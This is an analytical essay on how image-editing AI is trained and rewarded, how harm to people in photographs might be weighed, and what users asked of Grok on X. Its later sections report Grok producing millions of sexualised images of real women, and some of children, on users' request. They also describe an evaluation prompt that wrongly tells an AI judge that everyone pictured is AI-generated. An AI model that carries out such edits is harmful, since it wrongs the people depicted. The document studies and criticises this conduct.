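The developer alternates between training the editor to score higher on $U - \lambda H$ and measuring average harm to adjust $\lambda$, the weight on harm. If average harm is above the cap, the developer raises $\lambda$, and if it is below the cap, the developer lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the swimwear edit scores 1 and the editor makes it. If that pushes average harm over the cap and $\lambda$ rises to 0.5, the same edit scores −0.5 and training discourages it.

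A cap is therefore still a weighted objective, but training finds the weight. The final weight shows roughly how much average user reward the developer would gain by loosening the cap by one unit.

The best-known use of this method is in language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They first required every response to meet a safety limit, but relaxed this to a limit on the average across responses because they had no practical way to guarantee the stricter one for every prompt and response. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from about 53 percent to about 2.5 percent.

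Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to image generators in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models Using Constrained Learning*. They required minimum levels of several rewards at once and used multipliers to find the weights, which met the requirements better than weighting the rewards equally. Their work leaves open where a developer would get a reliable score for harm to a stranger.

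A low average rate of severe violations can still allow many of them. If a provider caps severe violations at one per thousand edits and users make ten million edits a day, the editor may produce 10,000 severe violations every day without exceeding the cap. A cap of one per million would still permit ten. If additional edits to holiday snapshots doubled the daily total to twenty million, the first cap would permit 20,000 violations, even though nobody would be safer.

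Calculating the violation rate over only the relevant requests helps. If 100,000 of the day's requests are to sexualise a real person, a cap of one violation per thousand such requests permits 100 violations. But all 100 might concern pupils at the same school. And if the cap applies to a harm score instead of the number of violations, a thousand edits that each do 0.005 of harm count the same as one that does 5.

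### A limit on every edit

A hard constraint applies to each picture separately. The training goal then has this ideal solution, if the original editor could also refuse:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,U(x,y)/\beta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[H_d(x,y) \le h_d \ \text{and}\ H_a(x,y) \le h_a\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the edit stays within both harm limits, $h_d$ for the depicted person and $h_a$ for the audience, and 0 if it exceeds either. A zero rules out the edit regardless of the user's reward, so if $h_d$ is 4, the editor refuses the swimwear request whether that reward is 2 or 2,000. Harms to the depicted person and the audience are also no longer added together, so the unwanted tears, with a harm of 3 to each, would pass if both limits were 4.

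A trained network rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so a provider has to add a guardrail, a separate check that can block the edit. Guardrails make errors. If the check misses one severe violation per thousand edits, the public sees 10,000 severe violations a day, the same number as under the cap.

The two rules still give a provider different incentives. Under the cap, those 10,000 pictures are within the limit. If the editor improves and falls below the cap, the penalty on harm drops, and training may allow more harm, up to the cap, to please users. Under a hard constraint, each picture is a failure that the provider should trace, remove and learn from. Minnesota's nudification law follows the second approach, since it penalises each unlawful use regardless of the average.

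When a provider can't estimate harm well, a hard constraint forces the editor to refuse many harmless requests to be sure of stopping the harmful ones. This is a good argument for having few hard constraints and defining them narrowly. Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its own list short. It accepts that a hard constraint will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, because it values reliability over flexibility on a few grave matters.

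### Who sets the weights

All three versions require someone to choose a number. This will usually be the provider, which earns money from users but not from the people in their photographs. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites Gabriel and Keeling's point that an AI system can advance its developer's interests at users' expense. With image editors, the developer and the user may both gain from giving little weight to harm to strangers, so no customer complains and the bias is harder to notice.

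In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), LaCroix argues that alignment is a matter of governance, and that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Giving harm to the colleague a weight of 0.4 answers this directly, because one point of reward to the user then makes up for 2.5 points of harm to the colleague. Few companies would want to publish that ratio, but defenders of aggregation can fairly say that companies without a published weight still make such trades, and that outsiders could challenge them more easily if the number were public.

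However, the weight means little by itself. If a developer rescaled the harm model so that every harm was ten times as large, the break-even weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.04 without any change to the editor. The user's reward is based on raters' choices between pictures, and its points are not units of happiness. The public would learn more from seeing the hardest cases the editor accepts and refuses than from seeing the weight.

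Constantin reports that OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance in its new Model Spec. This is better than no consultation, but the people who respond will probably be those who use the products or follow the industry. A randomly chosen panel, with places reserved for people who have been targets of fake pictures, would represent more of those affected. The panel could recommend how to weigh different interests or what limits to set, and the provider would have to explain any recommendation it didn't follow.

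### Many small pleasures against one grave wrong

Scanlon's best-known example concerns Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and suffering electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers could free him at once by cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, but millions of people are watching. Most readers think the rescuers should cut it, however many viewers there are. Scanlon explains this by comparing Jones's complaint with each viewer's individually, since no single viewer's loss is remotely as bad as Jones's pain.

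A humiliating picture that spreads online has the same structure. Suppose that putting the colleague in swimwear does 5 points of harm, counted at full weight, and that 100,000 strangers each get a thousandth of a point of amusement, or 100 points in total. A training goal that includes viewers' pleasure then favours the edit by a wide margin, which grows as more people see the picture.

Aggregators reply that a larger audience adds to the colleague's humiliation as well as to the total amusement, so it is unfair to count only the amusement. They also argue that some pleasures should not count. Harsanyi, who wanted to maximise average welfare, excluded preferences based on malice or sadism, and amusement at a stranger's humiliation is a good candidate for exclusion. Excluding it would stop the mocking crowd's pleasure from outweighing the colleague's humiliation, but somebody would have to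 decide which pleasures are malicious.

They also reply, more generally, that everybody accepts trades of this kind. The philosopher Alastair Norcross pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet people tolerate the higher one for the sake of many small conveniences. An image editor similarly brings millions of people modest benefits at some risk to a few. If no number of small benefits could justify a chance of grave harm, the provider would have to withdraw the editor, since no guardrail is perfect. Refusing to count numbers would also leave the provider with no reason to prefer a policy that exposes ten people to a grave wrong over one that exposes a thousand.

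Opponents can answer that the risks of driving fall on nearly everyone, and that most people exposed to them also get to use the roads. The risk of a sexual deepfake falls mainly on women, including women who have never opened an image editor. Someone who undresses a colleague in a photo also chooses a victim, unlike a careless driver. The aggregator will say that the provider, unlike the user, has chosen nobody and is dealing only with a statistical risk. This seems right about the decision to offer an editor at all. But it does not excuse a provider that recognises a request as an attempt to sexualise a stranger and carries it out, because the provider then knows that the edit targets a particular person.

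Some philosophers take a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve allows claims to add up only if each is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. Many people's need to restore damaged pictures of dead parents might then count against a small risk to somebody's privacy, but no amount of passing amusement would count against a sexual deepfake. An AI image editor following this view would always refuse to commit the gravest wrongs and would weigh the interests at stake in everything less serious. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar approach, in which Claude imagines all the people who might plausibly send the same message. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to do terrible harm, and should help with others even if most senders mean ill, because the harm is slight.

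### Speaking for people who are absent

Every version of the fourth view requires knowing how much an edit matters to people who take no part in making it. The depicted person is different in nearly every request, and the audience may not exist until years later. Raters can guess what these people would think, and surveys can show what people in general object to, but neither can show whether a particular colleague once lost a job over a doctored picture and dreads another, or finds the edit funny.

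According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Levine and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system anticipate the objections of affected parties before it acts. Under their theory, resource-rational contractualism, the system approximates the agreement people would reach if they could bargain, using an amount of computation that suits the stakes. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin think a modified version of the theory, centred on impartial deliberation, could help to identify principles for alignment.

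An AI image editor that weighs every affected interest might anticipate the objections of both the woman in an arrest photograph and its viewers before adding tears to her face. In obvious cases, this takes little effort and is probably accurate. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas would have wanted more, because he distinguished reasoning alone about what others might accept from giving them a chance to answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* cites research finding that current language models' simulations still fall short of proper standards of deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

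Those who favour weighing reply that nobody could hold a hearing before each of ten million edits, so a rough estimate of a stranger's interests must be better than counting them as zero. This is persuasive for edits whose harm the provider can later put right. When the edit is sexual, an estimate is a poor substitute for consent, because even a correct guess would take the decision away from the person depicted. People affected by an edit also need a way to complain afterwards, and the provider could use their complaints to correct its estimates.

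## What the ratings used in training measure

Providers would have less need to estimate the harm to strangers if ordinary ratings already reflected it. The ratings might, because raters, like most people, probably dislike cruelty and deceit, and an editor trained on their ratings could learn to avoid some of the edits they object to. Whether it does depends partly on what developers tell the raters to judge, and several research teams have published their instructions.

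### What EditReward's annotators scored

Wu and colleagues collected 9,557 edit requests for the reward model EditReward, more than half of them from a single public benchmark. Annotators scored each edit from 1 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction and, separately, on its visual quality. These scores produced more than 200,000 pairs in which one edit scored higher than the other.

An edit could score 4 for following the instruction only if it did everything the user asked and nothing else. Annotators were to mark down edits that reflected a misreading of the request, carried out only part of it or left the picture unchanged. Visual quality meant plausible light and shadow, no blur or seams, and general appeal. An edit scored 4 for visual quality if it was "undetectable and appealing", and 2 if it was obvious and looked unnatural.

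The guidelines contain no rule about consent, real people or deception. If an edit changed a photo of a calm protester to show the person weeping, an annotator following the guidelines would give it full marks as long as the tears were lit realistically and the placard in the background had not changed.

Wu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to measure how far annotators agreed. It was 0.668 for following the instruction and 0.597 for visual quality, which is respectable for matters of taste. But these figures cover only those two questions. Annotators could agree completely that tears added to an image look real and still disagree about whether anyone should have added them.

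The scores do improve editors. Wu and colleagues used EditReward to pick the 20,000 highest-rated of 46,000 training examples, then trained an open editor, Step1X-Edit, on them. Its score on a ten-point benchmark rose from 6.44 to 7.09, while training on all 46,000 raised it to 6.78. With Chinese instructions, the selected examples raised the score only from 6.98 to 7.00.

### The criteria other developers use

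EditReward's omissions are typical. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts rank edits by how well they followed the prompt, how well they preserved the rest of the picture, and their overall quality. They used these rankings to test reward models. To train their own reward models, they used scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 instead of the human raters who normally represent the user.

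The evaluation prompt also tells the AI judge that everyone in the pictures is AI-generated, so it "need not worry about the privacy" of the people shown. This is probably meant to keep the judge from refusing to assess pictures of people. But the prompt makes this claim about every picture, including photographs of real people, for which it is false. The judge is therefore told to ignore privacy concerns that might otherwise have affected its assessment of those photographs.

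In *ReasonEdit*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain its scores in words. They collected more than 1.3 million human judgements, in which people rated the logic, accuracy and usefulness of written critiques rather than the edits themselves. The critiques assess each edit's visual quality, alignment with the instruction and preservation of content. None of these criteria covers whether an edit humiliates somebody, although a written critique could in principle point that out.

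*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests reward models on 2,251 pairs of edits. Five annotators had to agree unanimously on each pair. The test's criteria come closest to covering the depicted person, because they include preserving the identity of whatever the editor changes.

The training reports of two leading open editors follow the same pattern. Xu and colleagues rewarded one for obedience and likeness. They also had a reward for facial attractiveness, but used it only for pictures generated from text. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes rewards for following the instruction, consistency with the original and naturalness.

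| Source | Who or what judges the edits | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Trained annotators | Following the instruction without other changes; visual quality |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4.1 for training, experts for testing | Following the instruction; preserving the rest; visual quality |
| *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* | Expert annotators | Following the instruction; preserving the rest, including identity; visual quality |
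| Chen and colleagues | A model trained partly on human scores | Following the instruction; preserving content; visual quality |
| Xu and colleagues | A model trained on human scores, plus a face-comparison model | Following the instruction and visual coherence; keeping the face recognisable |
| *JoyAI-Image* | Gemini 3 Flash, plus a model of human preferences | Following the instruction; consistency; naturalness |

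### What the missing criteria imply

If no rating criterion measures harm to third parties, the reward does not penalize edits that cause it. The reward does not favor harmful edits either, so the editor will not necessarily learn to seek out ways to hurt people. A company may also block some cruel requests in its finished product by other means.

The rewards do discourage the editor from declining to make an edit, even when declining would protect someone. To stop the editor from earning points for consistency by changing very little, JoyAI-Image's developers combined the scores so that an edit that fails to follow the instruction gets a low total, however consistent it is. This makes sense if the user wants a car removed, but if the user wants a colleague shown in swimwear, the colleague would choose the unchanged photograph, which scores badly.

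Adding a harm score might not be enough to solve this. In the group-relative training that Xu and colleagues used, each reward counts only as a difference from the batch's average. Suppose every edit in a batch puts the colleague in swimwear and gets a harm score of 5. The average is also 5, so the difference is zero and the harm score has no influence on training. It would have an influence only if the batch also contained something less harmful, such as a refusal or the original photograph.

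### The protection in "change nothing else"

Nearly all these developers penalise changes that the user did not request, which gives the depicted person some protection. For example, an editor that slims a bystander while removing a car should lose points. The penalty exists for the user's sake, but it also serves the bystander here because neither wants the change. If the user asks for the bystander to look slimmer, the penalty no longer applies, even if the bystander would object.

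Reward models are also less reliable at judging whether an edit preserves the rest of the image than at judging whether it follows instructions. Wu and colleagues found that EditReward sometimes gave high scores to edits that had needlessly altered the background, although its annotators had instructions to penalise this. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* reports that the best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.83 on following instructions but only 0.60 on visual consistency. A version of EditScore scored 0.57 and 0.52 respectively. PreserveReward did much better on another benchmark, which suggests that developers can get better results by training a model for this purpose.

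Judging changes to a person's looks is harder still. The smallest EditScore model chose the edit that experts preferred in only 28 percent of pairs involving portrait beautification, and in 57 percent when Luo and colleagues averaged four of its scores. They attribute the low accuracy partly to people disagreeing about such edits. One of their examples is the request "Make the man handsome." The man might have had a view on whether the edit succeeded, but the method has no way to include it.

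### Changes to faces that nobody requested

Some edits harm the person depicted without the user intending it. A user might ask an editor to show a colleague in a business suit and get a picture that also lightens the colleague's skin. The user may not notice the change or may not mind it.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, tested for this with 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. They gave three open editors 20 instructions for each portrait, such as presenting the person as a senior executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

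Two AI judges compared the 5,040 results with the originals. They detected lighter skin in 62 to 71 percent of the edits, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 percent for Indian and Black people and 44 percent for White people. They also detected a change in apparent race in 14 percent of edits of Indian people and 1 percent of edits of White people.

Human raters saw much less skin lightening than the AI judges did. Seo and colleagues had people rate 500 of the edits on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no change in skin tone and higher numbers meant lighter skin. For the three editors, the human averages ranged from 3.18 to 3.22 and the AI judges' averages for the same pictures ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, so the shift people saw was only about a third as large. Some of that shift may reflect brighter lighting, since many of the instructions called for a new setting and the researchers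 did not measure the colours directly. Still, the human scores also differed significantly between racial groups, so errors by the AI judges are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

A larger study, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026), found different unwanted changes. It put photographs of celebrities through sequences of four edits to hair, accessories or the direction of the head, and evaluated about a million images from six editors. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, often altering the colour of someone's hair when asked only to restyle it.

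Almost all the editors made more of these changes to older faces and to dark-skinned men. Several also kept young people's faces more recognisable than older people's. But only two of the six showed a consistent bias by gender or skin tone in keeping faces recognisable or carrying out the request. Nair and colleagues did not count changes in skin tone itself, so they did not test for the lightening that Seo and colleagues found. Their evidence on age is also weaker than a million images would suggest, because the older group in one of their two collections consisted of 41 photographs of eight people.

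Neither study shows that preference training causes these changes, because neither compared the same editor before and after that training. Seo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the cause is the training data, the design of the editors or something else. Xu and colleagues did make a before-and-after comparison, and in the examples they published, the trained version kept faces closer to the original. They had added the face reward because their general AI judge repeatedly missed subtle shifts in identity. So preference training can reduce the problem when developers measure it, though a face may stay recognisable while its skin becomes lighter.

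Users can also reduce the problem themselves by adding a description of the person's visible features to the instructions. When Seo and colleagues did this with one editor, its race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people on a five-point scale. It fell by only 0.06 for White people, for whom there was little to correct. But the edits also followed the instruction less well, by 0.43 points on average. A developer whose reward puts obedience first would tend to sacrifice the appearance of the person in the picture when the two conflict. Seo and colleagues also object that this remedy gives extra work to the people whose portraits the editors are most likely to alter.

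### Whether rewarding realism helps people deceive

All these developers reward edits that look natural or free of flaws. This suggests that preference training makes misleading edits more convincing, because it removes flaws that would warn viewers, such as a visible seam around a fake teardrop. None of the teams tested whether viewers were deceived more often, though, and their results give mixed evidence for this inference.

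The best support comes from Luo and colleagues, who used EditScore to train two editors. On a benchmark for naturalness and freedom from flaws, one editor's score rose from 7.20 to 7.46 out of 10 and the other's from 7.61 to 7.95. These gains are modest, and the scores came from an AI judge. Viewers scrolling past a news picture may miss flaws that such a judge would catch, so removing those flaws may make little difference to them.

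Wu and colleagues' experiment with Step1X-Edit gives less support. The editor's score for following English instructions rose from 7.13 to 7.85, while its score for visual quality fell from 7.00 to 6.93. EditReward also gives higher scores to bright, saturated pictures that human judges consider overprocessed. An editor that learned to make such pictures might produce edits that are easier to spot.

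The improvement in following instructions may matter more for deception than the realism does. An editor that fails to follow "make her cry" is of little use to someone who wants to fake a news photograph, however well it renders skin. But a developer could hardly withhold this skill, because users also need it for harmless edits such as removing a rubbish bin. The same is true of realism, because a couple restoring a wedding picture want an undetectable edit as much as a forger does.

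### Scruples, filtered data and safety training

Annotators probably do sometimes give a low mark to an edit they find cruel, whatever the guidelines say, but quality control works against this. Wu and colleagues trained their annotators to apply the scales in the same way and kept checking samples of their work, so a 1 for a skilful but cruel edit would look like a mistake. When GPT-4.1 provides the training scores, no human annotator is there to mark an edit down for cruelty.

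Developers also filter their data. Wu and colleagues took their requests from public benchmarks and removed personal information and sensitive content, partly by hand. This helps, because training then never directly rewards a humiliating picture. But it weakens the argument about annotators' scruples, since annotators can't object to requests they never see. Filtering also may not protect people once the editor is in use, because an editor that has learned to turn a coat into a summer dress has probably learned much of what it needs to turn the coat into swimwear.

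In their ethics statement, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that better reward models could speed up the making of deepfakes, and they recommend watermarks and careful selection of data. They also write that EditReward "does not follow harmful or malicious instructions". For a reward model, the more relevant question is how highly it scores a well-made harmful edit. Their tests didn't measure this, only how well EditReward predicts people's preferences.

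The stronger reply is that providers can train an editor separately to refuse some requests, and can add guardrails outside the model. The published criteria don't rule this out, and the penalty for drifting from the starting editor would help preserve refusals learned earlier. But this protection would not come from the user ratings, so someone who wants the editor simply to serve its user cannot rely on those ratings to protect everyone else.

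### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test directly whether user ratings already protect third parties. They would recruit volunteers to lend photographs of themselves and look at the edited versions. Other people would write the editing requests, which would range from correcting the exposure to removing a companion or adding tears. The researchers would have to leave out sexual edits, because making them could cause the harm under study.

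Two versions of one editor, from before and after preference training, would each make several edits for every request. Annotators would score the edits and the original photograph on scales like EditReward's. The volunteers would say how strongly they would object if their colleagues saw each picture. Other viewers, who had not seen the originals or the requests, would describe what they thought had happened in the scene, and the researchers would count their false beliefs.

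The most important comparison would be among edits made for the same request, because preference training uses those differences. If the edits that annotators scored highest also led to the fewest objections and false beliefs, the ratings would already give third parties some protection, and a separate score for harm would add less. Comparing the edits with the untouched photographs would show whether annotators ever prefer to leave a person unaltered, and comparing the two versions of the editor would show whether training changes what third parties experience.

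The results could well differ between the two groups. Volunteers might prefer the highly rated edits because those keep their faces intact, but the same edits might mislead viewers because they look real. Training on user ratings would then protect the people depicted from clumsy edits but leave viewers worse off.

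## What users asked of Grok on X

The gaps in the ratings would matter little if users rarely asked for edits that the people in the pictures would object to. Most image editors handle requests in private, so outsiders cannot check how often this happens. But on X, users can ask Grok for an edit in a public thread, and it posts the edited picture there.

### From launch to partial block

xAI added image editing to Grok on X in late December 2025. Demand took off on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it.

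Many users asked Grok to undress or sexualise women, and sometimes children, in ordinary photographs. On January 5, one woman demanded that a sexualised picture of her be deleted immediately, writing that she had never given permission. The next day, Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world were objecting. The same day, X's head of product announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the pictures.

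X restricted the feature in two steps. On January 9 (January 8 in the Times's account), it limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis on X, though it still made some other revealing pictures of women. The block did not cover Grok's separate app and website. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the app was reportedly still undressing real people in pictures.

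Later checks suggest that the problem persisted. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, some of celebrities and one of an American politician. Those pictures could have been made before the block. But a September report from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, as Hutchinson wrote in *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

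### Three counts of the first weeks

Three groups estimated how many of Grok's pictures were sexual, each using its own definition. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) counted people in minimal attire. Conger and colleagues counted sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used the broadest definition in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

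| Source | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to January 8 | A realistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65% | About 3 million in 11 days |

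The results are closer than they first appear. Women appeared in 81 percent of the images that Bouchaud classed as minimal attire, so images of women in minimal attire made up about 43 percent of the total, close to the minimum of 41 percent that Conger and colleagues gave. The Center's figure is higher at least partly because it includes men and children and counts sexual poses as well as clothing.

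The Center's 65 percent estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000, so its sampling error is less than one percentage point either way. Its estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000, but sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and age is often hard to judge from a picture. All three groups also relied on AI to sort the images. Bouchaud checked 100 by hand, and Conger and colleagues reviewed a selection.

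None of the three checked whether the people shown had consented. As Engadget points out, the Center did not look at users' prompts, so its total combines edited photographs of real people with pictures of invented people that Grok made from text alone. It would also include a picture of a woman who had asked Grok to put her in swimwear. The number of pictures that wronged somebody could therefore be much lower than the estimated three million sexualised pictures.

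Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that called on Grok, at least a quarter of which asked for a picture. When people called on Grok in a reply, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5 percent of the time. This figure covers every use of Grok, including fact-checking, and the author of a post may not be the person in its photograph. But the conflict was clear in some cases, where teenagers, mostly girls, posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for something harmless, and other users then asked for sexual or otherwise degrading versions. Grok complied in every instance that Bouchaud describes.

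### A closer count in February and March

Public posts rarely show whether the person in a picture agreed to an edit. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology came closer to measuring this by examining each request together with the pictures.

Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, researchers visited Grok's public replies at random times and collected about two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok seemed to have complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent of the conversations with retrievable pictures. The share is 2.94 percent without the 57 conversations in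 which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

Even these figures don't show who consented, because some people may have agreed to let a partner or friend make the request, and a user who claims to be the person in the picture may be lying. A single reviewer made the final decisions so that others wouldn't have to see the material. In a test on 200 conversations, three researchers mostly agreed but sometimes differed over whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

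Most of the confirmed conversations combined several kinds of edit. About 60 percent involved making clothes more revealing, and 42 percent involved removing clothes or exposing more of the body. Only 5.2 percent involved replacing clothes with swimwear, the example X gave when it announced its block. The block may have worked for swimwear while users moved on to other edits, but there are no comparable earlier figures.

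In 85.9 percent of the confirmed conversations, the user targeted one person. Of all the people targeted, 80.9 percent appeared to be women. Content creators made up 25.1 percent, celebrities 23.9 percent and private individuals 22.7 percent. The AI model labeled gender presentation correctly for 99.5 percent of a test sample, but public role for only 52 percent. Fontana and colleagues think the figure for private individuals is probably too low, but the model often confused private individuals with content creators, and those mistakes could also have raised the figure.

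The confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those who had asked for images. Of these users, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56.2 percent of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. X could have prevented many of these pictures by suspending a small number of accounts, which supports the view that providers should deal with the users responsible. But the other 669 users appeared only once and accounted for the remaining 44 percent. Some had probably made requests that the sample missed. Suspending the rest would have come too late to protect the only person each had targeted.

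The 3 percent figure also doesn't measure what users wanted, because Fontana and colleagues studied only conversations in which Grok had made an image and so missed every request it refused outright. They counted only sexual edits, so an edit that showed a calm protester weeping would not have counted, even if the protester objected.

### Why 65 percent did not simply become 3 percent

The Center's figure of 65 percent for January and Fontana and colleagues' figure of 3 percent for March measure different things, so together they don't show that sexual images fell as a share of Grok's output. The Center classified images by how they looked, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received it. A picture of an imaginary woman on a beach, generated from a typed description, could therefore be included in the Center's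 count but not in the other.

Grok's users had also changed, since by February only subscribers could make images through its X account. Subscribers may have been more or less inclined than other users to ask for sexual edits. A percentage also does not measure volume, because 3 percent of a million images is as many as 30 percent of 100,000. Fontana and colleagues did not estimate how many images Grok posted in all.

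Missing pictures cannot explain the gap, because even if every conversation whose pictures had disappeared involved a sexual edit of a real person, the share would rise only to 5.8 percent. Some decline seems likely, since Grok had begun to ignore most requests for bikinis. To measure it, somebody would have to find the requests behind the January images and apply Fontana and colleagues' definition.

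### Making, targeting and publishing in one step

Before Grok, someone who wanted to circulate a sexual deepfake of a colleague had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and post it. Each step took some effort, and the user could still decide not to share the result.

Fontana and colleagues point out that X combined these steps into one. The photograph was often already in the thread, so the user only had to write a reply. Grok answered with a public post. Philosophers disagree about whether a sexual deepfake that nobody else sees wrongs anyone, but users who requested one in a reply on X could not keep it private. The picture could also appear directly beneath the original, where people who knew the person pictured were likely to see it.

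One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. By their estimate, Grok posted that many sexualised images of women about every five hours. The comparison is loose, since videos take more work to make and some of Grok's images may have been consensual or shown nobody real. But most people who saw Grok's images had not gone looking for a deepfake forum.

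Engadget reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. In an earlier test that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported some intimate pictures on X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringement. X promptly removed the pictures reported for copyright infringement but removed none of the others within three weeks, so its procedures protected copyright owners better than the people pictured.

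### Investigations and lawsuits

British and European regulators opened investigations in January 2026 but have not reached decisions. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case on January 12, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risk that people in Britain would encounter illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. On October 14 it set aside the part of the case about children's exposure to pornography, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. It has made no findings on the rest. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

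On January 26 the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before deploying them, as the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok as a risk, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed its new ban on nudification tools as much as it needed to enforce the Digital Services Act.

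Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). In its complaint, Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature" and argues that restricting the tool to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. Both states are suing under consumer protection laws. Virginia accuses the companies of misleading people about their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. If Virginia wins, the people in the pictures will benefit only indirectly, because the suit concerns a wrong done to consumers.

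Some of those people have sued. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued over images made from school yearbook and homecoming photographs, according to Harrison Dupré (*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026). Other plaintiffs allege that Grok made naked images from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok produced (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, 2026). Clubic reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

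In a statement that Rankin quotes, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" for misusing the tool and says it tightened protections promptly.

### One bad product or a predictable result?

Defenders of user freedom can argue that the episode was the failure of one product, and that xAI should have done what its competitors did. They can cite Virginia's complaint, in which the state argues that most major AI developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and included few limits on sexual content. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk's post also seems to have set off the craze.

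Critics can reply that the competitors avoided the problem by refusing some of what users asked for, which is evidence against an editor that simply does whatever users ask. Grok came closer to fulfilling every request, and it produced sexual pictures of strangers on a huge scale.

The demand also exists outside X. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, found that most targets of AI nudification there were not celebrities. Some nudification services charge as little as six cents a picture. But people who ask for nudified pictures on 4chan are not typical users of image editors, so the study cannot show how common the demand is among everyone else.

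The critics are right that anyone who blames one product concedes that some limits are needed. But the defenders have a good point about how strict those limits must be. About 97 percent of the image conversations that Fontana and colleagues examined did not end in a confirmed sexual edit of a real person. A provider that accurately blocked such edits would not affect most users, but one that refused to edit any photograph of a person would frustrate many users because of a few.

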